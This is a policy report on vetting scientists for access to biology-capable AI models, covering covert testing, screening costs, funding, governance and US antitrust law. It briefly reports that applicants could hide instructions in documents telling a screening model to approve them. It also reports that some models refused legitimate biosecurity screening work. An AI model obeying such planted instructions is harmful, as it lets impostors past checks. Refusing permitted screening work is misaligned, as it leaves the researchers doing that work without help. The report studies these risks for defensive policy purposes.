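Comparing two checkers' files shows where they disagree, but not which impostors fooled them both. To measure how often impostors succeed, an independent tester has to submit fake applications and count how many are approved. Some might include a forged employment letter, while others might use the name of a real scientist who has agreed to take part. The body's reviewers should know that tests happen but not which applications are tests.

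DNA companies are the nearest precedent. *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening* describes a programme of tests that EBRC announced for 2024 and 2025. The tests would use customers with different attributes and sequences of differing risk to see how companies responded. In July 2026 Carter and colleagues wrote that EBRC was developing the customer profiles, and EBRC does not seem to have published results.

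Outside testing of customer screening has lagged behind that of sequence screening. EBRC (2025), responding to a presidential order on biological research, recommended that federally funded scientists buy only from companies whose sequence screening had passed an outside test. For customer screening, it asked for a declaration from the company.

If the tester sends 60 false applicants and the body rejects them all, the body may still wrongly approve some in the future. With a true error rate of 5%, the chance of 60 correct refusals would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. Because an error rate of 5% or more would produce a clean record less than one time in 20, the upper 95% confidence bound on the error rate is just under 5%. For any clean record, dividing three by the number of tests gives a quick estimate of this bound.

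| False applicants, all refused | Upper 95% bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 60 | about 5% |
| 150 | about 2% |
| 300 | about 1% |

One wrongful approval in 300 would raise the upper bound on the rate of wrongful approvals to about 1.6%, which is still informative. A firm should worry more about a body that won't publish its failures than about one that reports a single failure and explains what it changed.

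NIST researchers working on a test of DNA sequence screening proposed that a company should catch at least 95% of dangerous sequences. A vetting body would need about 60 clean tests to support a similar claim about impostors, and about 150 to support the 2% assumed in the examples above.

At the three hours per application assumed earlier, 300 tests would take 900 hours, or more than half of one reviewer's year. A common vetting body needs only one such programme, whereas five firms that recognised one another's approvals would need five, or 1,500 tests. Each firm should also have its own staff tested in the same way, because without the tests it has no grounds for believing that they are better than the body's.

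The tester should also include honest applicants, particularly those with personal email addresses or little-known employers, because a body that refused everyone would pass any test that used only fake applicants.

Even 300 clean tests don't directly measure an added chance of 1.4 in 100 million. They put an upper bound on the error rate, but the calculation also depends on the number of attackers and the harm they could do, which remain as uncertain as before. The results apply only to the kinds of deception that the tester tried. If the tester divides 60 tests equally among six tricks, each gets only ten, and the upper bound on the error rate for any one trick is about 26%. A real attacker will look for the trick that works best, and a state may be able to invent an entire institute, with a website and publications, which few testers could afford to do.

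The most important gap is still that neither audits nor false applications can expose a genuine scientist who means harm. These tests also cannot show who uses an approval afterwards. Senior scientists often set up an account with a DNA company and give the login to their whole laboratory, and EBRC's participants thought it would be extremely difficult to stop them. A biologist whom the body vetted properly could share her access to an AI model in the same way, and only the firm that runs the model could notice.

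## Who pays for a common vetting body

A common vetting body would do once the checks that several firms now do separately. Whether it would pay for itself depends largely on the cost of a check, and the best measurement of that cost comes from the DNA industry. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* (Acelas, Palya and colleagues, 2026) compared people with AI models at investigating customers who order dangerous sequences. The study, which came out as a preprint in February and in a peer-reviewed journal in July, is the source of the tenfold saving that Carter and colleagues cite.

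### What a check costs

The team built 41 customer profiles from real researchers found through publications, patents and news articles, and gave each one an imaginary order for a sequence of concern. Screeners checked whether the customer worked where she said, whether that place was a genuine life sciences organisation, whether her email domain belonged to it, and whether she or the organisation was on a sanctions list. They also looked for earlier work that would explain the order. Five language models did these tasks, once with web search alone and once with extra tools, including direct access to a sanctions list and to ORCID records. Two of the paper's authors did them by hand.

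A person took 15.6 minutes to check each customer, which comes to $14.04 at $54 an hour, a rate estimated from advertised pay for customer service staff at a DNA company. The best performer, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with the extra tools, cost 10 cents per customer. A person then spent a little over a minute reading its report and deciding what to do, which brought the total to $1.18. Human labour therefore accounts for more than nine-tenths of the cost of the AI-assisted check, and the total would rise to $4.60 if the reader took five minutes.

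Gemini answered the four questions correctly 90.2% of the time and the humans 89.0%, effectively a tie. With 41 profiles, the study could not reliably detect a gap smaller than 10 to 14 percentage points. A summary of the preprint, *AI-Assisted Customer Screening for DNA Synthesis Orders* (2026), gives 90% for the model and about 80% for the humans. Those are overall pass rates, which also count how well the screeners chose and cited their sources, and they should matter less to an operator than whether the answers were correct.

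The comparison probably favors the models. The two human screeners knew the field but were not professional customer screeners, and the team put much more effort into refining the prompts than into training the screeners. It also chose the tasks partly because they suited AI. The lead author, who graded the answers, could often tell whether a person or a model had written them. Another author works for Aclid, which sells screening software.

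Errors varied by country. For customers in China, the models failed to raise a warranted flag about the email address in 15.0% of cases, compared with under 5% elsewhere, mostly because they accepted personal addresses from reputable researchers. They also left 7.5% of sanctions checks on Chinese customers undecided, because some institutions are on one country's list but not another's. European customers had the highest pass rates. For American customers, the models missed 10% of affiliation problems and raised false alarms in another 10% of cases, but that result is based on only six profiles.

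A more serious limit is that all 41 profiles described real people with real records. In a small extra test, the team used a fabricated customer from "PathoSense Labs", whose web address imitated that of a Belgian biotech company. Eight of the ten model set-ups accepted the Belgian company's record as evidence for the fake customer. Acelas and colleagues also warn that an applicant could hide instructions in a document or web page telling the model to approve her. This evidence supports their recommendation that a person make every final decision.

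The team had to leave out several models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet, because they often refused the work on biosecurity grounds. All the models it tested came out before November 2025, so newer ones may do better.

### A budget for 100,000 researchers

Suppose 100,000 researchers each want access to models from five firms, and a common vetting body has fixed costs of $3 million a year for management, software, security, lawyers and audits. The common body would make 100,000 checks, instead of the 500,000 the firms would make if each did its own vetting.

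| Cost of one check | Five firms separately | Common body | Cheaper option |
|---|---|---|---|
| $14.04, by hand | $7.02 million | $4.40 million | Common body, by $2.62 million |
| $1.18, with AI help | $0.59 million | $3.12 million | Separate checks, by $2.53 million |

The common body saves money over letting everyone repeat the work only if a check costs more than $7.50. It avoids four checks per researcher, or 400,000 in all, and its $3 million cost divided by 400,000 is $7.50. Having a person spend just over eight minutes on each AI report would bring the cost of a check back up to that level.

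Even the result for manual checks depends on generous assumptions. At $14.04, the body needs about 53,000 researchers to break even, while Anthropic's offer of subscriptions to scientists covered 10,000. Those researchers must also want models from more than three firms on average, though many biologists will be content with one.

The sum also leaves out three large items, starting with deeper checks. The $14.04 and $1.18 cover only the work up to a first decision, not the emails, calls and further checking that follow if the reviewer asks for more documents. Acelas and colleagues cite a British estimate of £73 to screen the customer behind a flagged order. In a US government consultation described in *Enhancing Gene Synthesis Security*, many respondents said the greatest cost of screening was paying experts to review false alarms.

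Carter and colleagues explain why this work takes so long. If a customer's institution is unfamiliar or has no formal approval process, IBBIS guidance recommends verifying at least two signs that it is legitimate, such as its legal registration and biosafety training. Someone must then relate the customer's papers, grants or business plans to the sequences she wants.

A full review costs $162 even if reviewers earn a customer service wage, assuming three hours per application as before. If one researcher in ten submits an application difficult enough to need a full review on top of the $1.18 check, five separate firms would spend $8.69 million in total and a common body would spend $4.74 million. The common body is cheaper if more than about 4% of researchers need a full review.

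The study's second omission is the fixed cost to a firm of doing its own vetting, which includes writing prompts, connecting databases, and training and managing reviewers. If joining the common body saved each firm about $506,000 a year in these costs, the body would break even at $1.18 without any full reviews. Firms would not save all of these costs, because they would still need people to monitor users and judge which projects need which model.

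Researchers' time may be worth more than all the other items together. If an application takes a scientist two hours and her time is worth $50 an hour, avoiding four applications saves $400 worth of her time. For 100,000 scientists, that is $40 million. But the saving goes to scientists and their employers, so an AI firm deciding whether to join has little reason to count it. A government that pays for much of that time has more reason to count it, and could justify a subsidy even if the common body saved the firms nothing.

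### Why each firm would rather let the others pay

Suppose the body costs $3 million a year and is worth $1 million a year to each of the five firms. Its total value of $5 million exceeds its cost, so the firms ought to build it. But each firm does best if the other four pay.

| Firms that pay | Each payer's share | Each payer's net gain | Each non-payer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five | $0.6 million | $0.4 million | None outside |
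| Four | $0.75 million | $0.25 million | $1 million |
| Three | $1 million | Nothing | $1 million |
| Two | $1.5 million | Loss of $0.5 million | $1 million, if the body survived |

A firm that free rides, as economists call it, by not paying while the others continue to pay raises its net gain from $0.4 million to $1 million. If a second firm stops paying, the remaining three only break even. If a third stops, the body would close, because the last two firms would not pay $1.5 million each for something worth $1 million to each of them.

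The firms could sign a contract that takes effect only if all five sign, so a firm that refuses gets nothing because the body is never built. This works well before the launch but less well afterwards. If one firm leaves in the third year, the other four still gain $250,000 each by continuing, so any threat by them to shut the body down is hard to believe.

A firm gains by leaving if its share of the cost exceeds the value of the benefits the body can withhold from it. The body can refuse to confirm approvals to a firm that doesn't pay, but that firm still benefits from fewer attacks, because preventing an attack spares every AI company the public anger and new regulation that would follow. If approvals account for $0.7 million of each firm's $1 million gain, a firm that leaves saves its $0.6 million share but loses $0.7 million, so it is better off staying. If approvals are worth only $0.5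 million, it gains by leaving.

Cheap checks make free riding worse. A firm that lost the body's approvals could run 100,000 AI-assisted checks itself for $118,000, far less than its $600,000 share of the body's costs. But if one researcher in ten needed a full review, the firm would have to spend $1.74 million to do the work itself. A body that handled only easy cases would therefore have trouble getting firms to keep paying.

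Withholding approvals from AI companies that don't pay can also harm the public. A small company that cannot afford its share may have a capable model, and without the approvals it may vet researchers badly or not at all. The body would do better to give such companies free or cheap access and threaten to withhold approvals only from firms that can pay.

### Six sources of money

The operator could raise money in at least six ways, which differ in how steady the income is, what behaviour they reward and who the operator would depend on.

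| Source | Stability | Incentive | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dues by firm size | Good while the largest firms stay | An extra applicant costs the firm nothing | Weaker if one firm pays a large share |
| Fee per check, paid by firms | Varies with applications | Operator wants volume; firms may want fewer or lighter checks | Depends on the heaviest users |
| Applicant fees | Varies with applications | Discourages casual applicants and poor ones | Little dependence on AI firms |
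| Philanthropy | Lasts as long as the grant | No financial reason to approve anyone | Depends on the donor and the terms |
| Public money | Varies with budgets and elections | Can reward benefits that firms ignore | Exposed to ministers |
| Compulsory levy | Strong once the law is in force | No firm can save money by leaving | Free of single firms, but not of the government |

An operator that earned money each time a firm looked up a valid approval would profit from approving more people. The operator should instead charge the same fee for every application it decides, whether it approves or rejects it. If it charged what each review costs, $1.18 for a routine check and $162 more for a full review, firms would have a reason to press for routine checks. In the example with one full review in ten, a flat fee of $17.38 per application would cover both.

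If applicants covered all the costs in that example, including the fixed costs, each would pay about $47. A drug company would hardly notice the fee, but a doctoral student might, and doctoral students are also the applicants most likely to give up. Applicant fees make an impostor pay again for every false identity, but a $47 fee will not stop a serious impostor.

Philanthropists have already paid for much of the early work. Carter and Butchello, whose paper was supported by the funder Sentinel Bio, want those who fund biological AI tools to pay for managed access platforms as well, and to offer free or cheap computing to developers who manage access properly. That could get a shared platform started, but a foundation may lose interest in paying reviewers' salaries after several years. Public money can be combined with corporate gifts, as at the UK AI Biosecurity Lab.

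A levy removes free riding most directly, because a firm owes the money whether or not it takes part. Once it has paid, it may as well use the approvals. After the Enron scandal, the US Congress created a board to inspect auditors and funded it through a compulsory fee on listed companies, with larger companies paying more. The board does not have to please any one company, but the Securities and Exchange Commission must approve its budget. An AI levy would need a similar law that defined which companies owed it.

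### Membership fees at ORCID and the Internet Watch Foundation

The nonprofit ORCID charges researchers nothing for their identifiers and gets most of its money from membership fees paid by universities, publishers and funders. According to tax data reproduced by Civic Intelligence, it lost about $410,000 on income of $3.58 million in 2018 and had a surplus of about $730,000 on income of $4.72 million in 2020. It spent $3.99 million in both years, so the whole recovery came from higher income. Fees for its services made up about four-fifths of the increase.

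ORCID says it finished 2025 in its "strongest financial position ever", having added 125 organisations that year. Its record suggests that members will keep paying for a shared registry for years, even if it is free to the people listed in it. But ORCID does not vet researchers, who open their own accounts, so each new account costs it very little. ORCID also spends money on finding members, and classed 24% of its spending as fundraising in 2018 and 14% in 2020. A vetting operator with only five firms to bill would spend less on this.

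The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a closer match, because its staff make difficult judgements on behalf of competing companies. It is a British charity whose analysts find images of child sexual abuse online and give members digital fingerprints to block them with. Its income rose every year, from £4.53 million in the year to March 2021 to £7.05 million in the year to March 2025, according to the Charity Commission's *Financial history INTERNET WATCH FOUNDATION*.

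The smaller sources of money were much less steady. Government grants fell two years running and then rose by 42%. Donations ranged from £19,000 to £444,000. The total kept growing because most of it came from charitable activities, mainly membership subscriptions and grants.

The IWF's *Trustees' Annual Report & Accounts* (2025) records 210 members and grants of £795,000 from Nominet, which runs the .uk domain registry, and £526,000 from the Home Office. Spending was £7.17 million, slightly more than income, because the trustees had planned to use savings from earlier years to adapt to Britain's Online Safety Act.

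The IWF sets its dues by band. In March 2020 the lowest band started at £1,085 and the highest at £81,185, according to its *Trustees’ Report* (2020). It has since offered smaller companies Image Intercept, a free tool for detecting known images. A vetting body could likewise charge small AI developers low fees or give them free tools. Larger firms would cover the cost, but they would also benefit if their smaller competitors stopped admitting people the larger firms had refused.

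Members elect three of the IWF's 11 trustees through a Funding Council, so they have a voice on the board but no majority. IWF's *Trustees Report 2022* (2022) also assured members that the IWF would not change its remit or fees without their agreement. This helps members budget, but a vetting operator that gave the same assurance might be unable to pay for more covert tests if its members disliked the results of the last ones.

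The IWF's trustees list reliance on key funders among their main risks, even though it has 210 members. A common vetting body with five equal payers would lose a fifth of its dues if one left. To protect itself, the IWF aims to hold enough in reserve to run its hotline and essential support for 12 months. It puts that at £4.77 million, and in March 2025 it had 113% of that amount. By the same rule, a vetting body that cost $4.74 million a year would need a reserve of about the same amount, in addition to its first year's budget.

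### Donations at Let's Encrypt

The certificate authority Let's Encrypt issues certificates for free. Its nonprofit parent, the Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), describes itself in its *Annual Reports* as "100% funded by charitable contributions". The number of websites it served grew from 492 million to 762 million during 2025, according to ISRG's *2025 Annual Report* (2025). Tens of thousands of people have donated since 2015, so nearly all the websites use the service without paying for it, yet it has lasted ten years.

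Let's Encrypt uses software to check who controls a website, so issuing one more certificate costs it almost nothing. A vetting body whose applicants increased by half in a year would need many more reviewers, and its donors might not increase their gifts to match. Even Let's Encrypt stopped emailing website owners about expiring certificates in 2025, mainly to protect their privacy but also to save money and work.

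ISRG, which runs Let's Encrypt, announced €1 million from the Sovereign Tech Agency, a German government body, to prepare the service for quantum computers that could break today's encryption. A government could likewise pay for a particular project at a vetting body, such as its software or its covert tests. Such projects have an end date, so the operator could survive if the government did not renew the money.

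### Combining the sources

It makes sense to pay for the operator's different kinds of costs in different ways. Dues from the five firms suit the $3 million of fixed costs, which hardly change with the number of applicants. If the firms paid 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10% according to size, the largest would owe $900,000 and the smallest $300,000. The firms whose models the researcher wants to use would split the flat fee of $17.38 per application, which would cover reviewing. A foundation or a government could provide the opening reserve as a one-time gift that it could not take back.

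The dues contract should run for several years and require a year's notice before a firm leaves. If the largest firm left, it would still owe $900,000, and the operator would have 12 months to find another payer or cut costs. A firm that never joined could still free ride. If a legislature later required AI companies to vet biologists, it could replace the dues with a levy and make that firm pay too.

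## Keeping large AI firms from controlling the standard, and what competition law allows

In the five-firm funding example, the two largest firms would pay 55% of the dues. If votes were proportional to dues, those two firms could set the vetting standard by themselves. Large firms also employ many of the people who understand the models best, so a standard-setter needs their help and cannot avoid some of their influence, but it has to keep them from controlling the standard.

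Competition law, which Americans call antitrust, lets a researcher or a rival firm sue over a rigged standard. It also makes honest firms nervous about cooperating, because a joint decision about whom to serve can look like a boycott.

### How a large firm could gain control

The most visible way for large firms to control the standard is through votes. Giving each firm one vote helps less than it seems to, because AI firms own parts of one another. Microsoft owns roughly 27% of OpenAI, according to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*, and Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic. If the six companies in the Frontier Model Forum each had a vote, all but Meta would have an ownership tie to another voter.

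Funding is a less visible source of influence. A firm that pays 30% of the operator's budget doesn't have to threaten to leave, because the director can guess what would happen if it did.

Lending staff is a third way for AI firms to gain influence. A new body will be short of virologists and may accept some on loan from the firms, but a reviewer who expects to return to OpenAI in a year has a reason to keep her old colleagues happy. The firms' experts can also settle questions before anyone votes on them. The Frontier Model Forum's biology group, which includes specialists from the member firms, is working towards common approaches to risk thresholds. A standard-setter that adopted those thresholds would save a lot of time, but it would also be accepting the members' judgement about which capabilities are dangerous.

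The firms also control most of the data, including test results and user logs. A firm that wanted light checks for a new protein-design feature could publish its reassuring tests and withhold the worrying ones. Outsiders would struggle to contradict the firm without access to the same model.

Finally, a large firm can support rules that only large firms can afford. Suppose the standard requires every relying firm to keep a round-the-clock monitoring team that costs $2 million a year. A firm with 50,000 vetted biologists pays $40 per biologist, while a firm with 500 pays $4,000 and may stop serving biologists.

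### Too lax or too strict

A large firm could want lax checks on its own customers and strict requirements for its competitors. It might vote to drop the phone call for anyone employed by a big drug company, which would speed up its sales. It might also vote to require that every model at NTI's level 3 or above stay on the developer's own servers, which would shut out developers who publish their models' weights.

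The second rule might still be right. NTI's framework also treats a released model as riskier than a hosted one, with good reason. A rule that hurts a rival may also protect the public, so excessive strictness is harder to detect than laxity. It helps to ask whether the firms proposing the rule have published evidence of the danger, and whether a rule that costs less to follow would give the same protection. For example, if a small developer could buy monitoring from an outside service, the standard need not require an in-house team.

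The firms' other safety proposals already face the same suspicion. In September 2026 Dario Amodei called for slower AI development and asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering certain safety conversations. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), responded that companies which want both new regulations and an exemption are "asking for barriers to entry", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, objected to rules written by a few commercially aligned firms. He has his own commercial interest, but he is also the kind of competitor who would be hurt by a standard that large firms control.

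A standards body dominated by the largest AI firms may soon exist. OpenAI said in September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on one, which The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) describes as modelled on the regulator that oversees American brokers. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026), citing a report by The Information, says it is provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would operate independently of government and set benchmarks for the three companies' public safety commitments. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg rejects industry-wide coordination. The reported plans do not mention vetting researchers, but the three companies, which have the most important biology programmes, would find it convenient to add.

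FINRA, which regulates US brokers, has three protections that the new body would lack. US law requires most brokers to join it, the Securities and Exchange Commission has to approve its rules, and members of the public outnumber industry representatives on its board. The AI companies could copy the public majority, but only a government can provide the other two. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the firms first wanted federal oversight.

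### The founders' seats at the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism

Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) in 2017 to help one another find terrorist videos and images. A member that finds such a file can add its hash, a digital fingerprint, to a shared database. Other members can then look for matches on their own sites and decide what to do about them. The database held about 2.4 million hashes in 2025, according to GIFCT (2026).

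GIFCT later became a separate nonprofit with its own staff, but its founders kept control of the board. Under GIFCT's *Governance* rules, Meta, Microsoft and YouTube each have a permanent seat, and the members elect up to two more companies each year, so the founders hold three of at most five seats. GIFCT had 32 members in 2024. If that number has held, there are two seats for the other 29 companies. Discord and Twitch, which Amazon owns, hold those seats in 2026, and Meta chairs the board.

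GIFCT says it added two elected members to its board based on recommendations from a 2021 human rights assessment, but it did not add them until 2025. Companies with permanent seats had little reason to act sooner. An AI vetting body that postponed adding outside seats might face a similar delay.

GIFCT's founders originally funded it. GIFCT's *Independent Advisory Committee Annual Report 2024* (2025) notes that the organisation has reviewed its funding model, but it is unclear how much of the budget still comes from companies on the board. A researcher deciding whether to trust a vetting body would want to know how much of its budget comes from companies on its own board.

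GIFCT's advisory committee is supposed to bring in outside views. According to the *IAC Terms of Reference* (2026), it guides the board and writes an annual report on priorities and past performance. The committee has made 31 recommendations, including some to strengthen the board's own governance, and has praised GIFCT's progress on many of them. But it has no vote, so the board can ignore the remaining recommendations.

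The committee's membership also appears not to match its rules, which say most members should come from civil society. GIFCT's website lists three people under that heading and eight governments or intergovernmental bodies. Counting a chair and vice-chair from civil society would raise the three only to five. The current chair, Jonathan Russell, works for a violence-prevention group and previously worked on terrorism prevention at Meta (GIFCT, 2025). His experience is relevant, and there is no sign that he favours his former employer.

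Before the committee began, civil liberties groups wrote to the four founders with concerns about it and about GIFCT's growing role in regulating what people post. APC, a network of digital rights organisations, published the letter. Groups like these usually fear that companies will remove too much, including news footage and evidence of war crimes. A hash does not reveal the picture it came from, so an outsider with a copy of the database could not tell whether an entry was propaganda or journalism.

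GIFCT is still active. Its *News & Updates* records responses to violent attacks in Romania and Malaysia in October 2026. That month, GIFCT also announced in a joint post with its board that it would change how it involves outsiders. It is unclear whether outsiders will gain or lose influence.

GIFCT's founders kept a majority of its board when it became a separate nonprofit. A common vetting body with the same constitution would give large AI firms control over decisions about their customers and competitors. GIFCT's history does not prove that the founders used their power badly, however. They built something that other companies use, and a vetting body might never exist if the largest AI firms refused to start it.

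### Taking safety controls away from the firms

*Biosecure-LLM Framework*, a paper by Palmer, Potter and colleagues from a 2026 conference on cyber warfare, would go much further than changing a board. It argues that companies that build AI models should not control the systems that restrict the information those models provide. AI companies currently write their own safety rules, enforce them and judge whether they have complied, which the paper compares to letting drug companies approve their own drugs. Such a company is always under pressure to relax rules that annoy customers, and it controls the evidence if something goes wrong.

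Palmer and colleagues propose a filter between the user and the model. Its first layer checks each question for attempts to trick the model and for organisms, materials or techniques on official control lists. The second layer checks the answer for usable instructions and replaces dangerous passages. The filter logs which rule it applied, using a technique from the public logs of web certificates that prevents anyone from secretly altering the record. The filter doesn't need the model's weights, so in principle someone other than the AI company can run it. The paper suggests a new regulator, an existing agency or a certification body that industry funds but does not govern as possible operators.

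Even if an outsider could run the filter, it would not follow that one should. The claim that separation is practical also rests only on a description of the design. The paper calls this design a proof of concept but reports no test of how many dangerous answers the filter catches, how many harmless ones it blocks or how much it slows the model down.

The paper by Palmer and colleagues is also too optimistic about outside bodies. It warns that AI companies have far more resources and political access than any early regulator would have. That is a good reason to fear that companies would capture the regulator, yet Palmer and colleagues say little about who would appoint its leaders or how it would pay for experts. An industry-funded certification body could end up with a board like GIFCT's. They also consider only the danger that companies will make the rules too lax, and not that large companies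 might want strict rules to burden smaller ones.

Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium screen their own customers under rules they wrote themselves, yet the paper cites gene synthesis screening as an example of safety oversight kept independent of commercial interests.

An outside filter would have practical problems too. It would have to read every question a drug company asked, including questions about unpublished work, even if the log kept only a scrambled record. Anyone who ran an open model on their own computer could also bypass it.

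An independent vetting operator would capture part of the benefit at much lower cost. It would take the decision about a researcher away from the company that profits from her subscription, and it would not read what she later asks the model. The firms would still control the monitoring, so their conflict of interest there would remain.

### When firms jointly refuse someone

The Sherman Act, the main US competition statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat a few kinds of agreement, such as price-fixing, as illegal "per se", so defendants cannot argue that theirs did no harm. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", asking whether the agreement harms competition more than it helps. A private plaintiff who wins can collect three times its losses.

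In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a manufacturer sued after the American Gas Association twice refused to give its gas burner a seal of approval. The association's members included gas utilities and Radiant's competitors. Radiant claimed that the association's tests were not objective, that competitors had influenced them, and that the utilities would not supply gas for use in unapproved burners. Lower courts dismissed the case because Radiant had not shown harm to the general public. The Supreme Court revived it, holding that a joint refusal to supply gas would be illegal per se if Radiant could prove its claims. The Court did not decide whether the tests were unfair.

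Suppose OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agree not to serve any biologist whom the common vetting body has refused. If she runs a start-up that trains its own biological models, she could complain, much as Radiant did over gas, that her competitors helped to deny her approval and then cut off her access to their models. A university virologist would have a weaker case, because she would have to show that the refusal harmed competition as well as her own work. A small AI company could also rely on *Radiant Burners* if the large firms denied it the body's approval and persuaded cloud computing providers to boycott anyone without that approval.

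The Supreme Court later narrowed the rule in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985). About 100 office supply shops in the Pacific Northwest owned a cooperative that bought goods in bulk and returned its profits to them. The cooperative expelled one member, Pacific Stationery, without giving it a reason, notice or a hearing. Pacific said the cooperative had punished it for also selling wholesale, while the cooperative said Pacific had failed to report a change of ownership. A federal appeals court treated the expulsion as illegal per se because Pacific had no chance to defend itself.

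The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that expulsion from a cooperative is not automatically illegal unless the cooperative has market power or exclusive access to something that competitors need. The lack of a hearing did not by itself change this. The Court sent the case back for the lower court to consider under the rule of reason.

A rival AI company excluded from a vetting scheme would therefore have to show that it could not compete without the body's approvals. That would be difficult if the company can vet a routine applicant itself for about $1, because the body would then control nothing essential. The company's case would be much stronger if universities accepted only the body's approval, or if a law made that approval the only practical way to meet a duty to vet users.

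The legal risk of refusing a biologist depends on whether she can get comparable help elsewhere. Three firms that offered most of the strongest restricted biology tools would probably have market power together, so a binding agreement among them to refuse her would be risky. An agreement that let each firm make its own decision, so that one might still accept her, would be much easier to defend.

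Safety may not be a sufficient defence under competition law. The National Society of Professional Engineers once forbade its members to discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer, and argued that bidding on price would lead to dangerous buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this defence because it assumed that competition itself was harmful. An antitrust expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) cites the case as a reason agencies should not weigh lost competition against safety benefits.

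Firms could make a better argument for a vetting scheme. If they would otherwise withhold a dangerous capability from everyone, checking users lets them sell it to more people, which increases competition to supply biologists. The firms would need evidence for this, and the argument would not justify refusing a biologist simply because she competed with them.

### When an insider rigs the standard

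A vetting body can also be held liable for the actions of someone it trusted. *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982) concerned the society's widely used safety code for boilers. Hydrolevel made a device that shut off a boiler's fuel when the water ran low, and had begun to take customers from the dominant manufacturer, McDonnell & Miller. A McDonnell & Miller executive was vice-chairman of the committee that interpreted the relevant part of the code. He and the committee's chairman helped prepare a letter asking the society about devices like Hydrolevel's. The chairman drafted the reply, which suggested that such devices were unsafe, and McDonnell & Miller's salesmen showed it to customers.

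The Supreme Court held the society liable for what these volunteers had done in its name, even though it had not approved the scheme and gained nothing from it. The society had given the volunteers authority, and they had used its reputation to damage a competitor. The Court thought that liability would encourage such bodies to prevent this.

A small nonprofit operator should worry about antitrust liability for the acts of staff on loan from AI firms. If a virologist on loan from a large AI firm refused a start-up's application because it competes with her employer, the start-up might be able to sue the operator, even if the operator's director knew nothing about it. The same could happen if she wrote an official interpretation that put a smaller AI company's model at level 4 and her employer's sales staff sent that interpretation to customers. An operator with a few million dollars might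 not survive a judgment for triple damages.

*Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) concerned a vote on a standard. Many states and cities adopted the National Fire Protection Association's electrical code as law. A maker of plastic conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, wanted the code to permit its product. Allied Tube, the largest American maker of steel conduit, and other steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the change, and paid for them to attend. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390.

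Allied argued that the law protected its campaign because it was trying to influence the governments that adopted the code. US antitrust law generally leaves companies free to lobby officials, even for rules that would hurt competitors. The Supreme Court held that this protection did not cover harm that the private standard caused by its own effect in the market. Allied's recruits had an economic interest and made the decision themselves, whereas a lobbyist only asks a public official to decide. The Court also said that private standards can benefit competition if experts judge proposals on their merits and the procedure prevents biased members from controlling the result.

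Under this ruling, OpenAI could ask Congress to ban the release of powerful biology models' weights. It would have a much weaker legal defense if it paid 50 friendly scientists to join the standard-setter and vote to exclude open models. Packing a vote to exclude independent biologists, who might develop competing tools, would raise the same problem. Allied's recruits broke none of the association's rules, so following the voting procedure would not be a sufficient defense.

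### What the 2004 standards law protects

In 2004, Congress reduced the legal risk for standard-setters with the Standards Development Organization Advancement Act. Courts must judge a qualifying organisation's standards work under the rule of reason instead of condemning it automatically. If the organisation notifies the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of starting the work, a successful plaintiff can normally recover only actual losses from it, instead of triple damages.

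To qualify for the Act's protection, an organisation has to develop voluntary standards by consensus, with open participation, a balance of interests, due process and a way to appeal. Three AI firms that wrote a vetting standard in a private meeting would not qualify. The Act does not protect companies that fix prices, divide up customers, or share more detail about costs and sales than the standards work reasonably requires.

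It also leaves the participating firms exposed to triple damages. If someone repeated the *Hydrolevel* scheme today, a society that had notified the agencies might owe only single damages, while the boiler company behind the scheme could still owe triple. This division of risk is sensible because it protects the body from ruin without rewarding the firm that corrupted it.

The Act covers both writing a standard and assessing whether something conforms to it. But Congress was thinking mainly about products and technical processes, and it is uncertain whether vetting a named researcher counts as such an assessment. A separate operator that only vets people might get no protection even if the standard-setter does. The two bodies should ask the Justice Department before relying on the Act.

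### US guidance since the 2024 withdrawal

In December 2024, the US Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their 24-year-old guidelines on collaboration between competitors as unreliable and told firms to consult statutes and court decisions instead. The guidelines had a safety zone for collaborations whose members together held no more than 20% of the affected market, according to Mondaq's *DOJ And FTC Seek Public Input For Guidance On Business Collaborations*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google together would probably have exceeded that limit, but the guidelines also explained how officials weighed a collaboration's benefits against its harm.

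In February 2026 the Justice Department and the FTC asked the public what new guidelines should cover, including how competitors share data and when they may set conditions for dealing with one another. In July, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) described the agencies as still working on the update, and they do not appear to have issued the new guidelines by mid-November.

Officials have hinted informally at what the law allows. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks existing law can accommodate safety cooperation and has offered to meet any AI lab with concerns. He cited a 2014 policy statement in which the agencies said that companies could share technical information about cyber threats without much antitrust risk. The statement distinguishes such information from prices,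 customers, costs and business plans. It would seem safe, then, for AI firms to warn each other that someone has forged an employment letter, but not to share a list of every drug company using Claude, because that would reveal customers.

Many of the AI firms' critics and some of the firms' own staff think the firms can cooperate without an antitrust exemption. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for a waiver to discuss safety with Anthropic and Google. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse". Most of the antitrust experts whom the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted in November opposed an exemption but welcomed guidance. One warned that industries have long used safety to justify anticompetitive standards.

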